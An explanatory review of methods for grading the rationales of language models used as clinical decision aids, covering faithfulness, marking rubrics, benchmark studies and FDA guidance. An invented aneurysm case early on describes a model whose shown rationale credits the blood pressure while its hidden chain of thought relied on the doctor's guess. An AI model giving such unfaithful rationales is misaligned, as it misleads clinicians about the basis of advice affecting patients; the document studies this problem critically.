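# Grading the reasoning of language models used as clinical decision aids

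## What a medical rationale is and why it is graded

A clinical decision aid is software that gives a clinician or patient advice about a particular case, such as the possible diagnosis, how urgent the case is, which tests to order or how to treat it. Many older aids apply fixed rules, such as an alert that appears when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. Language models have a much wider range of uses. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities*, describe interest in them at every stage of care, from sorting patients before a visit to diagnosis, treatment planning, record-keeping and follow-up. Unlike a drug alert, a language model can also write a justification for its advice, in fluent medical prose fitted to the patient. This justification is called the rationale, and researchers have developed a growing number of methods for grading it.

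Many current models are reasoning models, trained to work through intermediate steps in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The term first referred to a prompting technique in which the user got a model to write out its steps. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical language models, describes how developers then trained models to do this at length, and gives OpenAI's o1 series as the leading example. Some products show the user the whole chain of thought, some show a summary, and some show none of it.

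### One case, three texts

In an invented case, a family doctor gives a decision aid a note about a 67-year-old man, a smoker, with sudden severe pain in his left side. He fainted once at home, his blood pressure is 95/60, and he had a kidney stone four years ago. The doctor ends the note with "?aneurysm".

The model's answer is to call an ambulance now and suspect a leaking abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that has begun to bleed.

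The rationale below it is that, given this man's age and smoking, sudden pain with fainting and low blood pressure fits a leaking aneurysm better than another kidney stone.

The product hides the chain of thought, which starts with the kidney stone because of the history and lists several points in favour of it. It then cites the last word of the note as a sign that the doctor already suspects an aneurysm, and switches to that diagnosis.

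Nothing in the rationale is false. But someone who read the hidden text would form a different idea of where the advice came from, since the doctor's own guess seems to have done the work that the rationale credits to the blood pressure. ("Seems", because the chain of thought is also just text that the model produced, and it too can leave out whatever settled the answer.)

### Four questions about a rationale

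A grader can ask four different things about the paragraph that the doctor reads.

1. Is it medically correct? The grader checks each statement, for instance that smoking makes an aneurysm more likely. The share of the model's steps that are correct is the rationale's factuality.
2. Is it complete? Here the grader needs a marking key, or reference reasoning: steps that experts wrote for the case or took from a published report of it. Completeness is the share of those steps that appear in the rationale. If the key includes "ask whether he takes a blood thinner", the invented rationale loses a mark.
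3. Does it support the recommendation? A rationale can list true and relevant facts, all of them pointing to an emergency, and end with advice to book a scan for next week.
4. Is it faithful? Faithfulness is the degree to which the rationale reflects what actually determined the answer.

Correctness, completeness and support concern expressed reasoning, which is the reasoning written in the response, whatever process produced it. A grader with medical knowledge and a marking key can judge all three by reading the response. Judging faithfulness requires an experiment. To learn whether "?aneurysm" influenced the advice, someone has to delete it, run the case again several times (since outputs vary) and see whether the advice changes. Researchers have run a few such experiments on medical questions.

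Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo use this distinction throughout their review of marking schemes, *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026, revised in October). They point out that a model can write a complete and correct rationale that played no part in producing its answer, so checking the text cannot establish whether the rationale is faithful. They also caution that a changed answer in an experiment does not by itself show that the original explanation was faithful. In the invented case, if the advice changes when the doctor's guess is removed, the rationale left out a cause. If the advice stays the same, the guess was unnecessary, but that does not prove that the blood pressure mattered.

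### What graders take clinical reasoning to be

Medical education has no agreed definition of clinical reasoning, which makes the reasoning harder to grade. Different scholars treat it as a mental process, a performance that an examiner can observe, or the final decision. Jiang and colleagues adopt a working definition of clinical reasoning as the process of combining and updating information from different times and sources to form, revise and justify a picture of the patient's problem and to reach defensible decisions about further tests and treatment. They chose this definition with long hospital records in mind, where a later entry may overturn an earlier one.

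The review found no single marking scheme that covers every part of that definition. Existing schemes assess fairly well how a response sums up the problem and weighs the possible diagnoses. They cover uncertainty less well, and faithfulness least well. The review may have missed a scheme, because one person screened the sources and the team kept no complete log of its searches.

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) also propose their own scheme in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*. It has seven domains: factual accuracy, quality of the reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, handling of time, handling of uncertainty, safety, and communication. Graders score from 1 to 5 against written descriptions. Within the reasoning process, they give separate marks for validity (whether each step follows from the evidence), coherence (whether a reader can trace the path from evidence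 to conclusion), efficiency and completeness. For completeness, a response gets a 2 if it omits one critical component and so weakens its conclusion, and a 3 if it has every critical component but lacks some supporting steps. A response can take a different route from the expert's as long as it is clinically sound.

Two of the rules deal with problems that any such scheme faces. Graders judge a list of possible diagnoses on what was known at that point in the case, so a model loses no marks for failing to rank first a disease that only later tests revealed. They also record safety errors with a separate flag. Before anyone sees a response, the case writers list the actions and omissions that would be dangerous, and graders flag any response that contains one, however well it scores elsewhere. In the aneurysm case, they would flag "Book a scan for next week." The absence of a flag means only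 that the response made none of the listed errors.

Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether two graders using the rubric would give the same marks, or whether the marks are related to anything that matters to patients. For now, the rubric is only a careful description of the distinctions graders should make.

Every study of this kind needs to check whether its graders agree, and the usual measure is kappa, which measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. Kappa is 1 when they agree on everything and 0 when they agree no more often than chance predicts. Correcting for chance can make a large difference. Two graders who each pass nine rationales in ten at random will agree on 82% of them, but their kappa will be zero. The correction matters more now that many studies use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's response. The October review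 by Jiang and colleagues cites an audit of 21 model judges, covering about half a million judgements, in which raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points above kappa. Much of a reported "90% agreement with doctors" may therefore be due to chance.

### Why the final answer is not enough

All this takes a lot of work, whereas marking only the final answer takes little. The standard test of final answers is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing examination, most of them built on a vignette, a short written patient case. Models can now answer nearly all of the questions correctly. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6.1 Sol on all 1,273 test questions in October 2026, at a low reasoning setting, and it got 96.86% right. A better model could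 improve on that result by at most 40 questions.

Freyer and colleagues also ran three models at both lower and higher reasoning effort. With more effort, GPT-6 Luna's exam score rose by 1.02 percentage points and Qwen3.8-27B's by 1.34, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell by 0.94. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the exam scores reveal almost nothing about how the extra effort affected the models' reasoning.

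Models do not score near the ceiling on every medical benchmark. In September 2026, *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models, and the best two, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, tied at 94.7% on MedQA, against 87% for human experts. On MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams, the same two models reached 83.8%, below the experts' 90%. The study also removed the answer choices, and mean accuracy across twelve of the models and three sets of questions fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. That may be partly because a question written for four options can have several defensible answers without them. Even so, a drop of 31 points suggests that a good part of the usual score depends on seeing the right answer among the choices.

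A model can also get the right answer from memory, because the questions are public. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer choices and asked them to reconstruct the question, and Qwen 3.7 Plus produced a recognisable version 26.8% of the time. Memory does not seem to explain most of the score, though, because for every model the largest group of questions was those it answered correctly but could not reconstruct. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) cites earlier work in which models sometimes picked the right option when key parts of the question were missing. A correct answer gets the same mark whether the model reasoned through the case, recognised the answer in the list or remembered the question.

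Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, tried to measure how well a model's exam results predict its performance on real patients. They took MedQA questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis, and matched each question to ten notes from a large academic hospital, each with that drug or diagnosis in the physician's assessment and plan. GPT-4 got the real case right 29% of the time when it had answered the matching exam question correctly, and 28% of the time overall, so a correct exam answer was almost useless for predicting success on the real case. The ranking of the models also changed. Llama 3 came sixth of seven on the exam and first on the real records, while GPT-4 fell from second to sixth.

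These numbers are tentative. GPT-4 often gave no response to the real notes, which lowered its score, and two cases with the same correct answer may have little else in common. All seven models are also long out of date, so the size of the gap in 2026 could be quite different. There is still reason to doubt that an exam score measures clinical skill, and the later studies of answer choices add to that doubt.

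Even if exams predicted practice perfectly, there would be another reason to look past the answer, which is that a right answer can rest on a wrong reason. Researchers have found this in the diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis. In the invented case the advice was right, possibly because the doctor had already guessed the diagnosis. Suppose the next doctor, with a similar patient, types "?kidney stone". An aid that relies on the doctor's guess will advise sending a bleeding man home with painkillers, and its record of correct answers would not have revealed this risk.

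### Something for the clinician to check

The remaining reason concerns the doctor who receives the advice. *Critique of impure reason* argues that when the doctor and the machine disagree, the doctor needs the machine's reasoning to work out where they differ. This idea has legal weight in the United States.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. Its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), revised on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a small correction on 29 January, explains which decision aids fall outside that regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, as the FDA summarises it, excluded certain decision support software from the legal definition of a device. To qualify, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from medical information,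 such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline. It must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional. The fourth criterion, which bears on rationales, is that the developer must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

For Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that developers state the product's purpose, intended users and inputs. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, and on what data. The output should include the patient information relevant to the product's recommendation and note what is missing or unknown. Developers may satisfy the statute without following these recommendations.

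Software that supports urgent decisions fails the criterion. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review anything, and that haste worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion. An aid intended for emergencies like the leaking aneurysm would therefore count as a device, however good its rationales. It is less clear which decisions count as urgent, because the agency again left "time critical" undefined, as the law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Software that advises patients or their carers cannot use the exemption either, because the statute covers only advice to professionals.

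One of the FDA's worked examples resembles the problem with language models. It describes software that reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. The decision is not urgent, but the software still fails Criterion 4 because the developer has not made clear which information from the record it uses or given enough detail about the training and validation data. The clinician also cannot find out which key variables influenced the recommendation.

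A language model will name its key variables whenever a user asks, but these may not be the variables that influenced its recommendation. An explanation is faithful if it names the variables that did, and the FDA's recommendations for Criterion 4 do not include a test of faithfulness.

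## Right diagnoses with wrong reasons: the rheumatoid arthritis study

Maharana, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning*, asked language models whether patients at a hospital in Bhubaneswar, India, had rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. The best model agreed with the doctor's diagnosis about 95% of the time, but specialists who read a sample of the models' explanations found nearly 68% of the reasoning incorrect.

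*Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra et al., 2026), a survey of reasoning models across the sciences, repeats the two numbers as a pair, describing a reasoning model that was 95% accurate while 68% of its logic was clinically wrong. But the arthritis study tested no reasoning models, took the two numbers from different samples of patients, and supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests.

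### Patients and prompts

The team collected 160 patient records through an online form, which medical staff filled in with the patient present. The form covered symptoms such as morning stiffness, swelling and rashes, and included a body diagram for marking where it hurt. The treating doctor's diagnosis served as the correct answer, and for 85% of patients it was rheumatoid arthritis.

Three of the six models came from OpenAI (GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo), two from Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and its predecessor, 1.5 Flash) and one from Alibaba (Qwen 2). All have long been superseded. The study tested each model in four setups. In the simplest, the model received only the patient's record. In the other three, it also had access to the records of past patients. In two of those three, one or two further calls to the model checked the first response before the final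 diagnosis.

Each setup was tested on 60 patients. GPT-4o got 90% right with no past records. With past records and a single call, Gemini 2.0 Flash got 78% and GPT-4o-mini 76%. If the 60 patients had the same mix of diagnoses as the whole dataset, a program that ignored the patient and always answered "rheumatoid arthritis" would have scored about 85%, higher than the last two setups. Maharana and colleagues argue that the mix doesn't matter because they were evaluating reasoning rather than training a model. That is a fair defence of the reasoning grades, but the study's main finding is a contrast between those grades and the accuracy, and the mix inflates the accuracy.

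The prompts matter even more. To get a diagnosis, the team told the model to write only "Rheumatoid Arthritis" or "Not Rheumatoid Arthritis". To get an explanation, they used another prompt, which already contained the diagnosis. This prompt listed twelve factors that the clinical team considered relevant, such as long morning stiffness and pain that worsens after rest and improves with activity. The model had to give points for and against the diagnosis and name other diseases the patient might have.

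So the model was justifying a diagnosis that the prompt had supplied. A mistake in the justification is evidence that the model explains badly, but not that the mistake produced the diagnosis. The abstract nonetheless ends with the claim that models "provide incorrect reasoning to arrive at the correct answer". In the terms used earlier, the specialists graded the correctness of expressed reasoning, and the study provides no evidence about faithfulness.

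### What the specialists found

The specialists read explanations for ten patients, five with the disease and five without. They graded each explanation as a whole, as correct, as having a "minor flaw" (partly accurate, with several errors) or as having a "major flaw" (entirely unsound). Some later benchmarks grade each step instead.

The paper gives results in all four setups for Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, a total of 80 explanations. The specialists rated 24 of them correct. The remaining 70% is close to the 68% in the abstract, so the abstract's figure probably counts minor flaws as incorrect. The paper applies that figure in different places to "reasoning", "reasoning tokens" and "explanations", which are not the same thing. Fewer explanations had major flaws, and the paper's percentages imply 19 of 40 for Gemini.

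The study had ten patients, so a single case changes a score by ten percentage points. The description of the grading also omits the number of specialists and any measure of how well they agreed.

Even so, the printed explanations contain mistakes, many of them obvious from the checklist in the prompt. One patient, a 45-year-old woman, had pain in her right wrist and hand that got worse with activity and better with rest. According to the checklist, pain that gets better with activity and worse with rest suggests rheumatoid arthritis. GPT-4o listed her pattern as a reason for the diagnosis, in an explanation that the specialists rated a major flaw. In another setup, the same model counted her relief from rest as evidence against the disease but still counted her pain on activity as evidence for it.

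Gemini 2.0 Flash counted a 61-year-old woman's worsening pain with rest as evidence against rheumatoid arthritis, on the incorrect grounds that inflammatory pain typically improves with rest. For a 39-year-old woman who did not have the disease, one of Gemini's reasons was that the past patients it had looked up were 49. The specialists rated that explanation only a minor flaw.

In explaining its diagnosis of a 31-year-old woman, GPT-4o listed "the final diagnosis given by the doctor is fibromyalgia" among the points against rheumatoid arthritis. For this patient at least, the explanation prompt must have contained the doctor's answer. Several of the printed records also mention an earlier diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis, which the models cite as strong support. A doctor would give it weight too, but Maharana and colleagues had in mind a tool for screening people early, with few specialists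 available, and many of those people would have no earlier diagnosis.

*Right Diagnoses For the Wrong Reasons*, an October 2025 conference abstract by the same group (Verma, Agarwal and colleagues), tested six models, including newer ones, on 50 new cases. It also used a better grading procedure, in which two fellows and a consultant rheumatologist assessed the explanations independently. DeepSeek R1 70B, a reasoning model, was the most accurate at 82%, followed by OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini at 80%. Since 84% of the patients in the dataset had rheumatoid arthritis, probably none of them beat a program that always gives that diagnosis.

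Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the most correct explanations, 36 out of 50. DeepSeek R1 gave 28, Gemini 2.5 Pro 10, and QwQ, another reasoning model, only 6. If DeepSeek's explanations came from the same setup as its best accuracy, at least 13 of its 41 correct diagnoses had a faulty explanation. This supports the title better than the first study's results did. But the grades seem unstable. Between 10% and 40% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's explanations were correct in the first study, depending on the setup, compared with 72% in the second. The cases, graders and rating scale had all changed, and any of them could account for much of the difference.

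### The same problem in medical images

A year before the arthritis paper, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) found faulty rationales behind correct answers in a larger and more careful study, *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*. In October 2023 and March 2024, they tested GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on 207 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) Image Challenge, a multiple-choice quiz on medical images.

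The prompt asked GPT-4V to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer, each in a labelled section. Unlike the arthritis models, GPT-4V therefore wrote its rationale before its answer, though this doesn't guarantee that the rationale determined the answer. Nine physicians from different specialties graded each section as correct, partially correct or incorrect, using the journal's explanation as a guide.

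GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6% of the time. Physicians scored 77.8% from memory, which was not a statistically significant difference, and 95.2% when they could look things up. GPT-4V's rationale contained a flaw in 35.5% of the questions it got right, or about 60 of 169.

Most of the flaws were in reading the image. The image description was faulty for 27.2% of the correct answers, the reasoning for 12.4% and the medical knowledge for 8.9%. In one case GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, came from the same disease. In another it counted three CT images when there were two. Some flaws may have been trivial, since a section could be rated "partially correct" for missing only minor details.

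Grading each section of the explanation separately is more useful than giving the whole explanation a single grade. A hospital that knew a model recalled textbook facts well but misdescribed one image in four would know to double-check its image descriptions.

This study also had a second group of physicians grade the 34 internal medicine cases to measure agreement. Kappa was 0.47 for the image descriptions, 0.56 for medical knowledge and 0.70 for the reasoning, so the graders agreed least about the image descriptions, where they found the most flaws. Physicians who had answered more questions correctly in their specialty also tended to find more hidden flaws (the rank correlation was 0.92). Each specialty had only one physician, so differences between the specialties might explain this. The more worrying explanation is that graders who know less miss more errors, in which case a low rate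 of flaws could reflect a weak grader.

Newer models do much better on image questions. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, published in February 2026, tested GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on Japan's national medical examination. All four scored between 95% and 98%, and Gemini got 96.1% of the image questions right. But the reviewers read only the incorrect responses, so the study could not have found flawed reasoning behind a correct answer.

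### The case for grading outcomes only

One could reasonably ask why a model's reasoning matters if its diagnosis is right. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of its mechanism. They do so because patients who take these drugs do better. Medicine also has a long record of treatments that had a convincing rationale but turned out to be useless or harmful. On this view, a decision aid should be tested as a drug is, by whether patients do better, and its explanations are irrelevant if it passes.

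The philosopher Alex John London defended this position in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argued that the explanation methods of the time could not justify a decision about an individual patient, and that developers should validate their systems thoroughly instead. Both works predate current language models, but the arthritis study arguably strengthens their case. If a model writes its explanation after the diagnosis, errors in the explanation are a poor reason to distrust the diagnosis, and the hospital could hide the explanations.

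*Critique of impure reason* takes the opposite view, treating the study of a model's reasoning behaviour as the medical equivalent of explainable AI and as more important than high accuracy.

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is a good example of outcome grading in practice. *Science* published the study of it on 22 October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes how the system coordinates a simulated panel of clinical experts, who decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revise their hypotheses as results come in. MAI-DxO runs on top of existing language models, and in the preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), it raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points.

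*SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes a benchmark that starts with a short case summary that does not reveal the diagnosis. The system then asks questions and orders tests, and a "gatekeeper" answers from the full case, inventing a realistic result if the case lacks one. When the system commits to a diagnosis, a judge compares it with the true one on a five-point scale, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. The benchmark also adds up the cost of the tests, but it does not score the panel's discussion.

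MAI-DxO got 83% of 304 difficult NEJM cases right. Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that doctors scored 22% without reference material and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On a separate set of emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%. The doctors were generalists, but a hospital would send such difficult cases to specialists or a team.

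SDBench partly measures the diagnostic process by adding up the cost of tests, so a system that orders every available scan will score badly even if it finds the disease. In that respect it is a tougher test than MedQA. It still doesn't support the comparison with drugs, because drug trials measure what happens to patients, while SDBench measures agreement with a published diagnosis in a simulation. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

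Rheumatology already has a randomised trial, but it does not settle the matter. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes the trial, which tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. Using the model saved time on each case but did not make diagnoses more accurate.

The comparison with aspirin is also flawed because a model can give the doctor a written argument about the patient, which aspirin does not. A rationale that wrongly explains away a rash could discourage a doctor from testing for lupus, even if the main diagnosis is correct. Hiding the rationale would prevent that, but it would also leave the doctor with no reasoning to check when the model is wrong.

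### Do wrong reasons fail when the case changes?

The usual reply to the outcomes-only view, as in the aneurysm case, is that a model that relies on some regularity in the test cases will fail on patients whose cases lack it. This prediction is plausible, but it needs to be tested. The earlier diagnoses in the arthritis records are a likely example of such a regularity.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". In their printed example, the correct answer had been "Reassurance", meaning that the patient needed no treatment. A clinician checked whether the new option was correct, and 68 questions passed. In March and April 2025, six models answered both versions of these questions, prompted to reason step by step. Bedi and colleagues argue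 that the change should make no difference to a model that is reasoning about the patient, because the patient is the same.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | 85.3–92.6% | 48.5–61.8% | 26.5–36.8 |
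| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

(Three models share a row because the paper's text and its table disagree about which of them had which fall.)

All six models did worse, and the two reasoning models lost the least. DeepSeek-R1 and one of the three models in the shared row had the same score on the original questions, but DeepSeek-R1 fell to 83.8% and the other model to 58.8%. Outcome grading on a fixed set of questions can miss a difference of this size.

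The fall may not measure a lack of reasoning, because the altered format may simply be harder. In an ordinary multiple-choice question, the candidate only has to find the best option. To choose "none of the other answers", the candidate has to be confident that every other option is wrong, and medical options are often defensible to some degree. The clinician's check suggests this too, since 32 of the 100 questions did not pass it. Models may also have learned from practice exams that "none of the others" is rarely correct, a habit that would hurt them in exams but not necessarily in patient care.

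Two additions would have helped to separate these explanations. Doctors could have taken the altered questions, to see how far their scores fell. The team could also have replaced a *wrong* option with "none of the other answers" in some questions, to see whether its mere presence confused the models. Without these, the size of each effect is unknown, but some dependence on the familiar options is hard to deny, especially since scores also fell when Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options.

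The experiment also changes the list of answers but keeps the same patient, whereas the reply to the outcomes-only view is about new patients. Bedi and colleagues did not grade the rationales, so their results cannot show whether the answers with bad reasons were the ones that failed.

A defender of outcome grading can accept all of this and reasonably ask for wider testing, with more hospitals, rarer diseases and altered questions. But nobody can test every variation, and rationales can help testers choose which ones to try first. The arthritis models repeatedly cited an earlier diagnosis, so the obvious next step is to delete that line from the records, run the same patients again and count how many diagnoses change.

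## Grading a model's notes like a doctor's: the 2026 Science study of o1

The specialists in the arthritis study gave each explanation one of three labels. Medical educators use a finer scale, the 10-point R-IDEA, to give trainee doctors feedback on their hospital admission notes. In April 2026 *Science* published a study in which physicians used R-IDEA to grade OpenAI's o1-preview. The model got full marks almost every time, but in the same cases it did not name significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses than doctors did.

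### How the scale works

R-IDEA is a revision of an older scale, IDEA. The letters stand for the four things a grader looks for: an interpretive summary of the patient's problem, a differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain it), an explanation of the leading diagnosis, and an explanation of the alternatives. With IDEA, graders rated these parts on a three-point scale that did not describe what earned each mark, and they often disagreed. Jiang and colleagues give its reliability as an intraclass correlation of 0.53 to 0.64, depending on the skill. Like kappa, an intraclass correlation is 1 when graders agree perfectly, and it falls as a larger share of the variation in scores comes from the graders rather than the notes.

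*Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool* (Schaye, Miller and colleagues, 2021) kept the four parts but based most of the grading on counting.

| Part | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 0–4 | One point each for key risk factors, the main complaint, its time course, and the use of precise or unifying medical terms, such as "volume overload" |
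| Differential diagnosis | 0–2 | 1 if the list or its ranking is only implied, 2 if the note states and ranks the possibilities |
| Explanation of the leading diagnosis | 0–2 | 1 for one piece of objective data, 2 for two or more |
| Alternatives explained | 0–2 | The same, for at least one alternative |

Three physicians scored 50 notes with the new scale, and their reliability was 0.84. Some of the improvement may be due to the graders, since all three had helped write the scale, and the IDEA figures come from other notes and graders. Schaye's team got 0.55 when they tried the old scale on 15 notes, but with so few notes the true value could have been almost anything from zero to 0.84.

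The team then graded 252 notes by 30 trainees. The average score was 5.75, and 53% of the notes reached 6, the team's threshold for high quality. Trainees averaged 3.37 out of 4 for summarising, but only 0.49 out of 2 for explaining the alternatives.

### Scoring a short note

Suppose a doctor writes this about the invented patient with the suspected aneurysm:

> A 67-year-old smoker has had pain in his left side since this morning and has fainted once. His blood pressure is 95/60. He most likely has a leaking aortic aneurysm, given his smoking and low blood pressure. A kidney stone is possible.

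The summary gets 3 points, for the risk factors, the complaint and the time course. It misses the fourth because it lists the faint and the low blood pressure separately instead of combining them under a term such as "shock". The differential gets 2, because the note names two conditions and ranks them. The explanation of the aneurysm also gets 2, for citing the smoking and the blood pressure. The note gives no explanation for the kidney stone, so the last part gets 0, and the total is 7.

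The doctor could easily raise that score to 10. The doctor would gain 2 points by adding that the man has had a stone before but that a stone would not explain his low blood pressure, and a third point by using the word "shock".

Suppose the note ends differently: "Most likely a kidney stone, given his previous stone and the pain in his side. A leaking aneurysm is possible." This version also gets 7, because R-IDEA gives no points for being right. Schaye and colleagues did not have the patients' full records, so they graded whether a note displayed reasoning and did not check its accuracy. They expected a supervising doctor, who would know the patient, to judge both. The scale also gives no points for the plan, so neither "call an ambulance" nor "send him home with painkillers" would change the score.

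R-IDEA is therefore closest to a measure of completeness, though it scores types of content, whereas a marking key would list particular steps. Jiang and colleagues add that scales from medical education depend on the assumption that what people write meaningfully describes how they reasoned. That assumption is much weaker for a language model.

### Seventy-eight perfect scores

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports six experiments. Five tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, and the sixth tested its successor, o1. Both models were out of date by the time the study appeared. The team had released an earlier version in December 2024 as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but the title in *Science* omits "superhuman".

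The R-IDEA experiment used 20 simulated patients from NEJM Healer, a programme that teaches clinical reasoning. Each case has four stages: the patient's arrival, questions about other symptoms, the physical examination and the test results. The model wrote an assessment at each stage, for a total of 80 responses. Two internists graded them, and a third settled disagreements.

o1-preview got a perfect 10 on 78 of the 80. GPT-4 had managed 47 of 80, attending physicians (fully qualified specialists) 28 of 80, and residents, who are still in specialist training, 16 of 72. These comparison scores came from an earlier study of the same cases, *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (2024). According to BIDMC's *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (2024), 21 attendings and 18 residents each worked through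 one case, with instructions to write out and justify their differential at every stage.

Counting only perfect scores makes the gap look larger than it is. According to The Hospitalist, the median scores in the 2024 study were 10 for GPT-4, 9 for attendings and 8 for residents, so a typical doctor lost a point or two. A doctor can lose those points by leaving out why an unlikely disease is unlikely. The prompt for o1-preview, by contrast, called for a summary of the problem, a ranked differential and a justification, which are nearly the scale's headings. The graders also saw o1-preview's responses without any doctors' responses mixed in, so they presumably knew a model had written them all.

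The two graders agreed on 79 of the 80 responses, with a kappa of 0.89. Because 78 responses ended up with the same score, kappa depends almost entirely on the others. At most three responses can have received less than full marks from either grader, and one more disagreement could have lowered kappa sharply. The kappa is therefore weak evidence that these graders could reliably separate a 6 from an 8.

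The 2024 study also counted responses that contained incorrect reasoning. GPT-4 made such errors in 13.8% of its responses, attendings in 12.5% and residents in 2.8%. The residents also had the lowest R-IDEA scores. They may have made fewer errors because they wrote less, in which case writing more raised both the score and the chance of an error. Brodeur and colleagues do not give a matching count for o1-preview in the *Science* article, so some of its 78 responses with perfect scores could contain mistakes.

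### Dangerous diagnoses in the same cases

A cannot-miss diagnosis is a dangerous condition that a doctor must consider even when it is unlikely, such as a leaking aneurysm in a man who probably has a kidney stone. For the 2024 study, researchers had listed the cannot-miss diagnoses for each NEJM Healer case, and three internists had checked the lists. Brodeur and colleagues counted how many of these diagnoses o1-preview included at the first stage, when it was given only what a nurse would record on arrival. Two of the 20 cases had no such diagnoses, which left 18.

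In the median case, o1-preview named 92% of the cannot-miss diagnoses, which was not significantly more than GPT-4, the attendings or the residents named. In about a quarter of the cases, o1-preview named 62% or fewer.

One interpretation is that a well-written rationale and a safe differential have little to do with each other. The scale gives some support to this, because a response can earn full marks for its differential and explanations by ranking two diagnoses and giving two pieces of data for each, even if it leaves out three potentially fatal ones. The residents' low error rate is also consistent with this interpretation.

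The other interpretation is that the experiment could not have detected a link even if one existed. Each group had only 18 responses (16 for the residents). If the other groups' results were about as spread out as o1-preview's, a comparison of this size would reliably detect only a gap of roughly 25 percentage points or more. Both measures were also close to their maximum. Nearly all of o1-preview's responses scored 10, so there was too little variation to test whether its better-written responses were also safer. The doctors' scores varied more, so one could check whether their responses that scored 10 named more of the dangerous conditions than those that scored 6. Brodeur and colleagues do not report that comparison.

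The second interpretation is right about the statistics, because a non-significant difference among 18 cases is very weak evidence that no link exists. But a hospital choosing a decision aid can't rely on a near-perfect R-IDEA record to show that a model will include the dangerous diagnoses, since o1-preview had such a record and still left out more than a third of those diagnoses in about a quarter of the cases.

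In the abstract, Brodeur and colleagues write that the model outperformed the physician baselines "in all experiments". Among the limitations, they acknowledge finding no robust gains over earlier models on the cannot-miss diagnoses, which they call "crucial".

### When 87% agreement means little

Another experiment used difficult NEJM cases from 2021 to September 2024, each with an expert's discussion of the diagnosis. o1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its differential in 78.3% of the 143 cases and put it first in 52%. Its accuracy was 79.8% on cases from before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones. The difference was not significant, so memorization of the published cases probably does not explain most of the result.

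The team then asked the model which tests it would order next, and two physicians compared its plan with what the patient's doctors had done. Of 136 plans, 87.5% scored 2 (nearly identical), 11% scored 1 (would have been helpful) and 1.5% scored 0 (would have been unhelpful). The physicians gave the same score to 113 of 130 plans, or 87%, but kappa was only 0.26.

Most of this is chance: as in the earlier example, two graders who each pass nine in ten at random agree 82% of the time. The physicians' 87% is 5 points better than that, out of a possible 18, and 5 divided by 18 is 0.28. (The published kappa also gives partial credit for near misses, so the match is only approximate.)

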